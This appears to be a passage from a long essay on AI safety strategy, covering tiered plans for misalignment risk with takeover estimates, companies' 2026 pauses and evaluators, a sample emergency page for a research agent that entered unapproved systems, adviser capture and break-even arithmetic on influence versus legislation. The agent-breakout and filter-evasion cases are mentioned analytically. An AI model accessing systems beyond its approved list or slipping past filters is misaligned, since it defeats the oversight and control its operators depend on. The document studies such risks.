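A senior Treasury official told the inquiry that writing a detailed plan for every possible emergency would have been impossible. Hallett accepted that a rigid plan would have been little use, but thought the Treasury could have listed its main options for a wide range of pandemics. Swagel and Kashkari made a similar list for the banks, and it was still useful when the first choice turned out to be wrong. But they had the advantage of planning for a crisis that had already begun, while Britain's planners had to guess at a future one.

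### Plans for different amounts of political will

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a forum post, argues for outlining plans for several possible futures before working out any in detail. Its author praises a report that considers four futures and favors the one in which governments build an "off switch", the ability to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. That future depends on the fewest conditions. Governments could also build the switch before agreeing whether to use it, so building it is a good example of preparing for a window of opportunity.

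The AI plans published so far differ most in how much political will they assume. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the possibilities by level of political will.

| Plan | Who has to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months, taken from its lead |
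| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Almost none beyond what the team can do as work continues |

Plan D is close to Shlegeris's scenario of ten worried employees. Greenblatt also has a Plan E, for a world with even less will.

He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. These are one researcher's judgements, which nobody can check against data. If they are roughly right, making Plan A one percentage point more likely, at the expense of Plan D, reduces the total risk by about 0.4 points. But most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the political will that each plan assumes, so writing an excellent Plan A doesn't reduce the risk if there is only enough political will for Plan D.

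Plans A and B would slow the takeoff, so they suit people who want to make the claim's first premise false. Plan C fits the claim best, because it gives one company's leaders a few months in which their choices matter enormously. But it requires a lead of at least two months. Epoch AI counted a new leading model about every seven weeks, so the leading company may not have had a lead that long unless it was keeping much better models secret.

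*The Checklist*, by Anthropic's Sam Bowman, is a plan for a single company. It divides the work into stages, including one in which AI does much of the safety research while people can still loosely follow what it is doing. One reader wanted to know how the plan ends and why that ending would be acceptable. Crisis plans often leave these questions unanswered, as Britain's ministers found when they had to decide how long a lockdown should last.

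In 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own Plan A, as a story. After several alarming AI releases, an American president proposes joint regulation to China, and China agrees. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the authors assumed that America would act wisely, but tried to make its rivals behave believably. They think China might agree because it shares many American worries about the speed of AI and the disruption it causes. Some readers were unconvinced, including one who called the story a wish-list and asked which politician could make such a deal, since it would take a right-wing president whom the left also trusted a little.

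The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants the world to stop the race to superintelligence, has drafted a treaty. Countries that signed would hold off from building superintelligence until someone could do it safely. The drafters admit that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would be costly for the industry and financial markets, but they still prefer it to a race. They also explain how its articles relate to existing treaties and what various people could do now to prepare for it.

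If a president suddenly wanted an agreement with China, MIRI's draft would probably be more immediately useful than the AI Futures story, because officials could start editing it that day. The story might do more to persuade a president to seek an agreement.

### What leaders picked up in 2026

The summer of 2026 fits Kingdon's account fairly well. The break-in at Hugging Face was the problem, the staff letter about pacing research was a sign of political interest, and there were plenty of proposals. In June, before the break-in, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move much too slowly for AI.

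Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: put outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperate internationally. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

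All three ideas predated the crisis. American regulators have kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports by May 2026, so moving evaluators into the company extended an existing relationship. Staff had already called for international cooperation in their letter.

The idea of companies pausing together dates back to at least 2023, when the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Coordinated pausing* by Alaga and Schuett. They proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and that a developer whose model fails should pause some of its work. Other developers would then hear about the failure and pause similar work. All of them would study the problem and resume only after meeting agreed safety standards.

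Another available idea was the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and offshore oil industries have used safety cases for decades, and by 2024 researchers had proposed them for advanced AI. After the September incident, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* that OpenAI would restart only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. That condition resembles a safety case, but OpenAI would judge its own argument.

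| Measure | Who brought it in | Progress by the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Amodei, then Altman | At work inside Anthropic, but with less access than the companies promised |
| Pausing after a failure | Each company's leaders and staff | Several pauses, with no scheme that makes rivals pause too |
| A safety case before training | OpenAI's leaders, in a weak form | A condition that OpenAI set for itself |
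| Coordinating the industry's pace | Amodei and the staff who signed the letter | A voluntary White House accord that doesn't limit speed, and Amodei's proposal for a law |
| International cooperation | The US and Chinese governments | An agreement to set up a hotline for AI incidents |

Measures that one chief executive could adopt alone made progress within weeks, while those that needed rivals or governments to agree have barely started. People had written proposals for the second group years earlier, so a shortage of plans was probably not the main obstacle. It also isn't clear that the old proposals caused the new measures, since a company could decide to stop a training run that has gone wrong without having read Alaga and Schuett.

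The example of the evaluators is the strongest argument for having a plan ready, and it also shows which details people had neglected. A contract might have settled the question of access in advance if it had set out what evaluators may see, whom they may tell and what happens if they leak a trade secret. In December 2026, a lawyer who drafted such a contract might well achieve more than someone who wrote another general argument for outside evaluation.

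### One page for one emergency

A leader in a hurry needs to know who does what, and on whose authority. In the example below, AI agents do most of a company's research, and one of them has just accessed a computer system without permission. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The security team or an outside evaluator confirms that a research agent entered a system outside its approved list |
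| Owner | The head of security, or a named deputy if the head doesn't answer within an hour |
| Legal authority | The company's ordinary control of its own computers, which the board delegates to the owner in advance |
| First day | Stop all research agents, cancel their passwords, and save the logs and models; call in the outside evaluators |
| Second day | Find out which systems the agent reached, warn the people who run them, and make any report the law requires |
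| Third day | The chief executive, the owner and the evaluators decide whether any low-risk work can restart with a person approving each step |
| Cost | Up to 14 days of research; if AI has tripled the pace, that is as much progress as the company used to make in six weeks |
| Stopping rule | Restart when the owner and the lead evaluator both sign that they know how the agent got out and have closed the route; if they haven't signed after 14 days, the board votes |
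| Expiry date | Three months after the last rehearsal |

The trigger needs the most care. If one false alarm a month stops research for three days, the company loses about a tenth of its research time, and its leaders will soon drop the plan. But a trigger that requires proof of serious harm would stop work too late. Reviewing past incidents would help, because the company can count how often each possible trigger would have stopped work and how often stopping would have been right.

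This page covers only one company's agents. If the danger is that every company is speeding up, the owner needs a second page about approaching rivals. It would name the person to call at each one and include a proposal that antitrust lawyers have already approved. A governor or president would need a different page, since they can't switch off a company's agents themselves.

The person named as the plan's owner should help write it. Jurkovic's test for outside research is whether a company's staff would share it on their internal chat, and the same test works for plans. Giving copies to deputies and to safety staff at several companies is also worthwhile, because nobody knows who will be in charge.

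### Leaving the planning to AI

One objection to preparing plans in advance is that, by the time a takeoff begins, AI may write better plans than any person could. An AI given an exact account of what had gone wrong might write a more useful plan in an hour than people had written in a year. The 2008 financial crisis partly supports this objection, because Treasury staff wrote most of the important terms in four days once they knew what they needed.

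But the Treasury also needed money and legal authority, and better drafting would not have supplied either. An AI couldn't make Congress vote sooner or give a company's staff practice at shutting down their systems. Checking compliance with a treaty might require new equipment in thousands of data centres. People who expect good AI advice later should therefore spend less time on wording now and more on whatever takes months to arrange.

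*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) accepts that many problems can be left for more capable AI to help with. It argues that others can't wait, because leaders will face some decisions before they have AI advice good enough to rely on, and because some opportunities close early. For example, countries might agree to share the benefits of AI while none of them knows who will be ahead, but a country with a secure lead would have much less reason to agree.

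Bowman thinks that by the last stage of *The Checklist*, when AI is far beyond human ability, an AI company will in most cases have already made its most important decisions. If leaders suspect that their best AI is misaligned, they also can't safely ask it for a containment plan, so they would need one from people or from an older model that they had better reason to trust.

### Carrying out a plan under pressure

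An organisation in a crisis may be unable to carry out even a good plan. Swagel describes "chronic disorganization" inside the Treasury and a haphazard policy process across the administration. When the Treasury took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, it promised each up to $100 billion, a figure that officials hadn't discussed properly and that the next administration had to raise. Nearly everything the Treasury did had a side effect that staff hadn't fully foreseen. For instance, when it guaranteed money market funds to stop investors from withdrawing their money, banks complained that they could no longer compete.

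The Treasury coped partly by choosing policies it could carry out. In the worst week of the crisis, Paulson told staff that their policies should be simple enough for markets to understand and decisive enough to end the doubt. He also insisted on the open support of Congress. Buying shares was much easier for markets to understand than auctioning thousands of different securities. In Plan C, Greenblatt also allows for what is feasible. He expects a company with only months to spare to hand safety work to AI in a rushed and perhaps "janky" way.

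Simple plans are more likely to work because they have fewer steps that can fail. If each step has a 90% chance of success and all must succeed, a ten-step plan works 35% of the time and a three-step plan 73%. Stopping is also usually easier than repairing. OpenAI managed to pause its training in the summer of 2026, but in September another agent still got past a filter.

Rehearsal helps with both problems. Britain never properly tested its 2011 strategy, so ministers discovered its faults during the pandemic. An AI company could practise the first day of the plan above in an afternoon, by holding an unannounced drill and timing how long staff take to stop every agent. If they take nine hours, or nobody can find the list of approved systems, the company can fix the problem before a real crisis.

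## Judging whether the influence would do harm

An adviser could win a chief executive's trust, see the company adopt and rehearse a sound plan, and still leave the world worse off. For instance, the company may have used the adviser's reputation to recruit engineers, or the adviser may have gradually come to share the company's interests. Better access doesn't solve problems like these, and success can make them worse.

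### Speeding up the race

Richard Ngo did safety research at DeepMind and later worked at OpenAI. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo 2026), he argues that safety researchers did much of the work that set off today's race.

At OpenAI, Amodei pushed for larger language models partly because he wanted one capable enough to discuss human values. He, Christiano and others also developed *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. They saw it as a first step towards supervising AI more capable than themselves, but it also made models much easier to use. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from a model more than 100 times its size.

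ChatGPT came out of this work and WebGPT, a project that let models browse the internet. Several safety researchers worked on WebGPT, and one argument for it was that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on human feedback at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and persuaded it to take language models seriously. Anthropic then built its own assistant and presented the work as alignment research.

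People who did this work often reply that somebody else would have done it. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo answers that the person most likely to have done the work instead was a safety researcher at another company, who was making the same excuse.

OpenAI's history gives each of them some support. Amodei's group left around the end of 2020, and OpenAI still released ChatGPT two years later. But to build it, OpenAI relied on the group's earlier work and on safety researchers who had stayed.

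If someone else would have filled the post, a recruit adds less good as well as less harm. Suppose a safety researcher would do 100 units of useful safety work in a job and, as a side effect, 40 units of work that speeds up the company. If the next applicant would have done 90 and 36, the researcher adds 10 units of safety work and 4 of speedup by taking the job. Counting all 100 units of safety work but only 4 of speedup would unfairly discount the harm but not the good.

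The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how people can supervise AI on work they can't easily check, gave a better defence in a reply to Ngo. He accepts that safety work has made AI more valuable, but thinks this is almost unavoidable because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment faults. He also thinks the situation could be much worse. Current AI could do a lot of damage but mostly doesn't, and it writes out much of its reasoning in words that people can monitor.

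Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of this to luck. He also isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad. His main complaint is that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended shouldn't have great power.

The Anthropic researcher asks himself whether he would be happy for every rival to have his research, and other insiders could do the same. Those who would be happy probably aren't doing the research to help their own company win. He admits that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of the work makes models more valuable and he would have to argue with colleagues about releasing it. Advisers and donors can ask what the company would lose if they left. If it would mostly lose help with recruitment and a reputation for safety, the critics are probably right about them.

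### Coming to think like the company

Ngo recently reread an old forum post about the safety community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also remembers accepting Altman's claim that rushing towards AGI would help safety, because he didn't want to face the possibility that it was insincere.

One of Ngo's readers, a researcher in Prague, thinks capture usually works by shifting people's beliefs until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful. On this view, hardly anyone decides to do harm for money, and clever people find better justifications. But this account comes from people looking back on themselves and their colleagues, and they may be judging both too harshly.

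Contracts can also stop people from saying what they still believe. In a post reproduced by Fortune (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton wrote that he signed a promise not to criticise the company so that he could keep his shares, and that the agreement also forbade him to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign and gave up his shares, which *OpenAI exodus* puts at 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would give up that much. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, says that AI companies began to restrict what their staff could publish and post online around 2022, as they turned research into products.

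Secret terms are a particular problem when a former employee becomes an official. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* named Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, among the former OpenAI staff who might be bound by them. It argued that people can't credibly evaluate or regulate a company they have promised not to criticise. OpenAI promised in 2024 to release former staff from these terms, but a reader of *OpenAI fallout* pointed out that nobody had confirmed that all of them had been notified.

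When asked in September 2026, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement. He said he had held no OpenAI shares when he joined the government, and he disagreed with the critics' reading of the terms. There is no sign that the agreement changed his work as an official, but for years the public couldn't take it into account.

Research on auditors gives firmer evidence that pay affects what people report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that auditors reported 7% of plants breaking the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The researchers assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and checked some of their readings.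 These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants polluted less.

A safety employee is in much the same position as the first auditors, because the company chooses and pays the person who is supposed to judge it. But the hope of a company job doesn't always make an official lenient. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the commission had on average been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show their skill.

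The best reply to the capture objection is that people who avoid capture by staying outside powerful institutions may remain unknown. Kokotajlo could warn the public effectively because he had worked at OpenAI. The Prague researcher suspects that a wiser Kokotajlo, who had refused to join, would have struggled to get noticed. Ngo thinks he and Kokotajlo both learned at OpenAI how to deal with powerful people who mislead them, but that most safety researchers there got worse at it.

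Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 is a current test of whether such influence does harm. A former OpenAI researcher resigned in protest from Constellation, a research centre where many AI safety groups work and where Christiano's ideas have been influential. The researcher saw the appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about AI companies. Someone else thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to give up speaking out publicly so they can reason with powerful institutions, while others stay independent.

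In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano estimates a 4% risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three, and says that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make the risk acceptable. This does not obviously read as the work of someone OpenAI has captured, though he also told readers that he had softened his tone because he was a director. The critics' prediction would look right if OpenAI released a model over serious objections from outside evaluators and Christiano neither dissented publicly nor left, and wrong if his committee used its formal power to halt a release.

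### Steering rulers in private

Even an honest, independent adviser may have no right to so much influence. A takeoff would affect billions of people, and they can't object to advice given in private. This would matter even if the advice were good, because outsiders couldn't tell whether it was.

Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) calls the AI safety community *structurally power-seeking*, meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, placing people in governments and companies, and trying to control what values AI has. He doesn't think this is always wrong, but thinks the community does it more than most advocacy groups because it feels great urgency, cares mainly about results, and focuses on elites.

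Ngo also claims that the world defends itself against people who do this. Since anyone who wants power can find a noble reason for it, people sensibly ignore the reasons and look at who would gain. He expects the struggle for power to get harder as AI becomes more important and attracts people who are extremely good at winning it. He advises informing the public, building safeguards against concentrated power, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI. He wrote this while working at OpenAI, which, as some of his readers complained, was itself seeking a great deal of power.

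As Ngo's account predicts, some critics have responded with hostility to warnings about AI danger, treating them as bids for money or power. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, wrote of AI safety experts in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that "they are paid to be doomers". Critics made similar complaints about the policy fellows Open Philanthropy helped fund. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

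Ordinary commercial interest explains much of the resistance too. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were early backers of Leading the Future, a *super PAC* (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums). It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to influence the 2026 elections. TokenFeed's *OpenAI explains who it is not speaking through* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the support from Brockman and his wife personal and said the company had given nothing to any super PAC. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation.

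Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had openly sponsored an AI safety law and answered to voters, unlike an unelected adviser with private access to people in power. If Ngo's mechanism were the main cause of the hostility, we would expect much less of it toward someone like Bores. A later review of Ngo's post makes a related criticism. The reviewer thinks that American politics will polarise almost any issue that becomes prominent enough, however cooperative its advocates are.

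So acting more openly may not reduce the opposition by much, but the moral objection to secrecy still stands. The usual reply is that leaders will hear from lobbyists even if safety advocates stay away, and that asking a government to restrict AI doesn't put the person who asks in charge of it. Both points are true, but neither is a reason for the request to be private. An adviser can check whether the influence is legitimate by imagining that a newspaper has published the request and the names of everyone at the meeting. It probably is if the only problem would be embarrassment about a trade secret, and probably isn't if the public would be so furious that the leader could no longer follow the advice.

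### Making the few more powerful

People who expect a few leaders to decide everything may help bring that about by sending those leaders talented staff, money and ideas, and by no longer supporting the legislatures, courts and rival centres of expertise that could restrain them. Someone who thinks an outcome is inevitable feels free to contribute to it, and so makes it happen sooner. Ngo calls a similar mistake "jumping down the slippery slope", in a passage that readers discuss in the comments on *What just happened? A Retrospective of AI Alignment* (2026). The forum post *Have we already lost* suggests that this kind of concentration has already occurred, since its author thinks the safety community has largely put its investment into Anthropic.

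One reply is that computing power costs so much that only a few companies could compete anyway, and a few hundred advisers and donors don't change that. Some of their money has even spread control by helping to fund Anthropic, which gave OpenAI another serious rival. OpenAI's founders had likewise wanted an alternative to Google and DeepMind.

But a new company also adds a competitor to the race, as Tallinn came to fear, so this reply strengthens the first objection. It seems better to increase the number of people who can say no to the existing companies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's proposals for outside checks against AI-enabled coups would do this, as would an effective union or a legislature that understands the subject.

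There is some hope of reaching a larger group. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, says that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them have backed its campaign for binding regulation. ControlAI cold-emailed politicians and told them directly about the risk of extinction. These are the group's own figures, and backing a campaign commits a lawmaker to little. British lawmakers also can't stop an American company. Still, a small organisation without special connections briefed far more people than sit on the boards of all the frontier AI companies.

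Judging a particular request means comparing how many people could stop the leader before and after the request is granted. Persuading a chief executive to let outside evaluators publish warnings without permission adds some people who could. Persuading a president to give the most careful company exclusive access to the best chips removes several, even if the company deserves its reputation for care.

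### Not knowing which advice is good

An adviser may also push a leader in the wrong direction. Some animal advocates who expect transformative AI soon therefore prefer work that gets results quickly, such as persuading farms to stun shrimp before slaughter. They can see whether it works, and it helps shrimp now, whatever happens with AI. They think the case for trying to shape the world after the transition is weak because the recommended action depends so much on whose guesses are used.

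A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a piece of advice would do 100 units of good if it's right and 100 units of harm if it's wrong. If the adviser has a 55% chance of being right, its expected value is

0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10

An adviser who ignored the chance of being wrong would overestimate the benefit tenfold. If that chance were 50%, the advice would be worth nothing, and doubling the adviser's influence over the leader wouldn't help.

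The safety community's advice has changed before. Some of its members used to argue for developing capable AI early to avoid a *hardware overhang*, in which chips pile up and AI then improves very suddenly once somebody learns to use them. Altman also argued this, and later tried to raise enormous sums to build more chip factories. Many safety researchers now take seriously the idea that AI could improve itself rapidly through better software alone, in which case the early progress brought the danger closer. Someone who had persuaded a chief executive to hurry in 2019 might now regret it.

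MIRI, which now wants a treaty to hold off superintelligence, is another example. One commenter on Ngo's earlier post recalls that around 2013 MIRI planned to build a safe, self-improving AI itself, using a small team. Ngo suspects this overstates how much MIRI's strategy depended on building such an AI, but a leader who took MIRI's advice both then and now would have received very different advice each time.

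The best reply is that some requests are good in most possible futures. An adviser can ask a leader not to seize power, lie about test results, or make irreversible choices. An animal advocate could ask a company not to build any fixed view of farming into its models. That seems less likely to backfire than teaching the models the kind of specific beliefs that worried Vaintrob and West.

Advising leaders to "keep options open" is less safe than it sounds. A company that delays may leave the decision to a more reckless rival, and it is dangerous for a government to keep open the option of commanding an AI army. "Do not seize power" is better advice, though the leaders who most need it are the least likely to listen.

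You can test whether a request is robust by putting it to people who disagree with you. If a vegan and a livestock farmer would both accept it, or if someone who expects AGI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 both would, it probably doesn't depend on one person's guesses. If only your friends like it, your chance of being right is probably closer to 50% than it feels.

### Limits an adviser could adopt

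Disclosure is the easiest precaution. Advisers could publish a page listing the leaders they advise, who pays them, which shares they own, and any agreement that restricts what they may say. Some agreements forbid signers from revealing that the agreement exists, so it would help if advisers also stated every six months that they are under no such agreement. If the statement disappears, readers can infer that they may have signed one.

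Ngo wants people to publish the beliefs their decisions depend on and to admit when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Ngo argues that if Amodei had said publicly that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward, its staff and supporters could have responded properly when it began to. An adviser can turn such a belief into an exit condition with an event and a deadline, such as "If the company releases a model that its outside evaluators opposed in writing, I will leave within a month and say why." The adviser should share the condition with someone who will remind them of it, because a captured adviser will have thought of an exception by the time the event happens.

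Stepping aside from some decisions can deal with a specific conflict of interest. The OpenAI Foundation says that Christiano, who is still a government adviser, will not work on matters involving OpenAI or evaluate any company's models in that role. This protects the evaluations from suspicion, but it means the government can't use one of its most experienced evaluators for them.

Outside review should copy the measures that worked in Gujarat. Neither the adviser nor the company should choose or pay the reviewer, and someone else should occasionally check the reviewer's work. Once a year, the reviewer could read the adviser's earlier predictions and list of changed decisions, interview a few critics, and publish an opinion on whether the adviser should continue. A funder that supports several advisers could pay for this from a common pool, but it shouldn't choose the reviewers if its own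 reputation depends on the result.

*Pragmatisation*, a reply to Ngo, objects that norms like these will have little effect on their own against so much money and political power. It argues for rules that fit companies' and governments' incentives and can be verified and enforced. Advisers can partly achieve this with a contract, agreed before they start, that sets out their limits and their right to publish their reasons if they leave. If the company refuses, they learn early how much honesty it will tolerate.

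## Deciding how much to stake on it

Someone who accepts all these cautions may still want influence over a few leaders. How much time or money to spend on it depends on the likelihood of a fast transition in which few people make the decisions, and on what the same effort would achieve elsewhere.

### Which dates favour which work

MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates by which AI might do all AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They set aside how likely each date is and ask which one would let a given effort do the most good.

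They distinguish two kinds of effect. *Takeover impact* comes from making it less likely that AI takes control from people. *Trajectory impact* comes from improving the future if people keep control, for example by preventing a coup.

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

So preventing a takeover is worth less if a tiny group would then own everything. Assuming no takeover, MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, of putting people with good enough values in charge, and of those people reflecting and cooperating well. Multiplied together, Taylor's estimates come to 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and MacAskill's come to 0.044 and 0.068. They disagree greatly about how good the future would be,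 but both rate it higher with the 2035 date, Taylor by roughly 30% and MacAskill by roughly 50%. Both rate 2045 lowest, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point if the date were 2035. She would have to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points to do as much good if the date were 2027. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced people who can start at once would manage this, because the field would be short of trained people with so little time. They doubt that funders would, because new projects can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. With more time, funders could build organisations gradually and might be able to hire as many AI researchers as they could pay for. People who want trajectory impact should probably plan for dates more than ten years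 away.

These thresholds don't account for how likely each year is. If the researcher thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, she needs a reduction of only about 0.65 to 0.75 points.

The estimates are rough guesses from January 2026, and MacAskill and Taylor say that repeating the exercise on another day could have ranked 2027 first. Their reasoning about influence seems stronger. The AI safety community has close ties to the leading companies now, and would lose much of its influence if a government took over or the lead moved to China. These ties are therefore worth most if AI research is automated soon.

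### Planning for a range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody should plan around a single date. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. When Ord wrote, even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gave only a 27% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive by 2028, his most likely year. Ord split Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later ones. An adviser whose only contacts work for Trump would be prepared only for an arrival in the current term.

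Forecasts also change too quickly for someone to switch careers with every revision and still finish anything. In a note added to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* in February 2026, Jurkovic moved his median from about the end of 2027 to the end of 2029, and he later moved it back. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that Kokotajlo also moved his main scenario, to 2027, after METR's November study. Mowshowitz thinks many people changed their forecasts too much.

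A slow project can be worthwhile even if transformative AI might arrive before it has an effect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a 20% chance transformative AI comes sooner, so a book keeps 80% of its expected value. If that chance were 60%, the book would keep 40%, which could still be worthwhile if it were several times better than the next best option. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI comes first.

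He wants governments and academics to prepare more for an early date, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging against it and are betting on it. His advice to them includes being less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose someone must choose between building a relationship with one company leader and joining a campaign for legislation. All numbers in this example are invented. One unit is the good that would result if the leader made the right choice at the most important moment.

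In a fast, concentrated transition, there is a 0.35 chance that this leader is the one who decides, a 0.5 chance that the adviser still has access, and a 0.2 chance that the advice changes the choice:

0.35 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.035

The tie is worth nothing in any other kind of transition. The campaign is worth 0.001 in a fast, concentrated transition, because most laws would come too late, and 0.02 otherwise. If *p* is the chance of a fast, concentrated transition, the two options are equal when

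0.035*p* = 0.001*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)

*p* = 0.02 / 0.054 ≈ 37%

*p* is the probability that the transition is both fast and concentrated. Someone who gives a 50% chance of a fast takeoff, and a 60% chance that few people control it if it is fast, has a *p* of only 30% and should join the campaign.

The table changes one number at a time, over a range that a reasonable person might consider.

| Number that changes | Range | Break-even chance |
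|---|---|---|
| This leader decides | 0.1 to 0.7 | 69% to 22% |
| Access survives | 0.2 to 0.8 | 61% to 27% |
| The advice changes the choice | 0.02 to 0.5 | 89% to 19% |
| Value of the campaign in a fast, concentrated transition | 0 to 0.01 | 36% to 44% |
| Value of the campaign otherwise | 0.005 to 0.05 | 13% to 60% |

The chance that the advice changes the choice matters most, because it could plausibly be almost anything. If it is below about 0.6%, the campaign is better even if a fast, concentrated transition is certain. Evidence from politics suggests caution, since getting a meeting is much easier than changing a decision.

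Competition reduces this chance further, because a leader can agree with an adviser and still do what the competition seems to require. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that since 2025 OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection. She adds that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

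The model undervalues a tie in one respect. Company leaders already make important decisions about safety, so a tie could do some good even without a fast takeoff. If a tie is worth 0.01 in other transitions, the break-even chance falls to 23%.

On the other hand, the model assumes that the advice is good. If an adviser has a 55% chance of being right, and bad advice does as much harm as good advice does good, the tie is worth only a tenth as much and the break-even chance rises to 89%. Campaigners can be wrong too, and if the campaign's value also falls by nine-tenths, the break-even chance returns to 37%.

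### What laws have achieved

Most of the laws that exist so far make companies disclose things.

| Place | Main powers or duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| California | Large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents; whistleblowers get protection | January 2026 |
| European Union | The European Commission can demand information, fine a company, or restrict a model | August 2026 |
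| New York | Developers have duties similar to California's | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Developers have similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Audits from 2028 |

The EU's powers arrived more than five years after the Commission's first proposal in April 2021. California moved faster, even though Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its first bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators had weakened it after industry lobbying. SB 53's first duties applied about two years after SB 1047 appeared.

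*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois, so a campaign in one state can affect laws in others. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that disclosure is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure would do little by itself to stop a takeoff that had already begun.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, which regulate AI auditors but don't require any AI company to have an audit (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). In November his government recommended much stronger measures. Under these, the state could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build its own successors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

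These are only proposals. Wiblin says a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, and he thinks AI could begin doing essentially all the work of building its successors by the summer of 2027. An urgency law would apply immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. But only the governor can call a special session, so even this campaign depends partly on persuading one person. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, welcomed most of the plan but did not mention the limit on AI building AI.

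Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, cites Jurkovic's estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California, so one more competent person might matter a lot. If a special session made the campaign worth 0.01 in a fast, concentrated transition, the break-even chance would rise to 44%.

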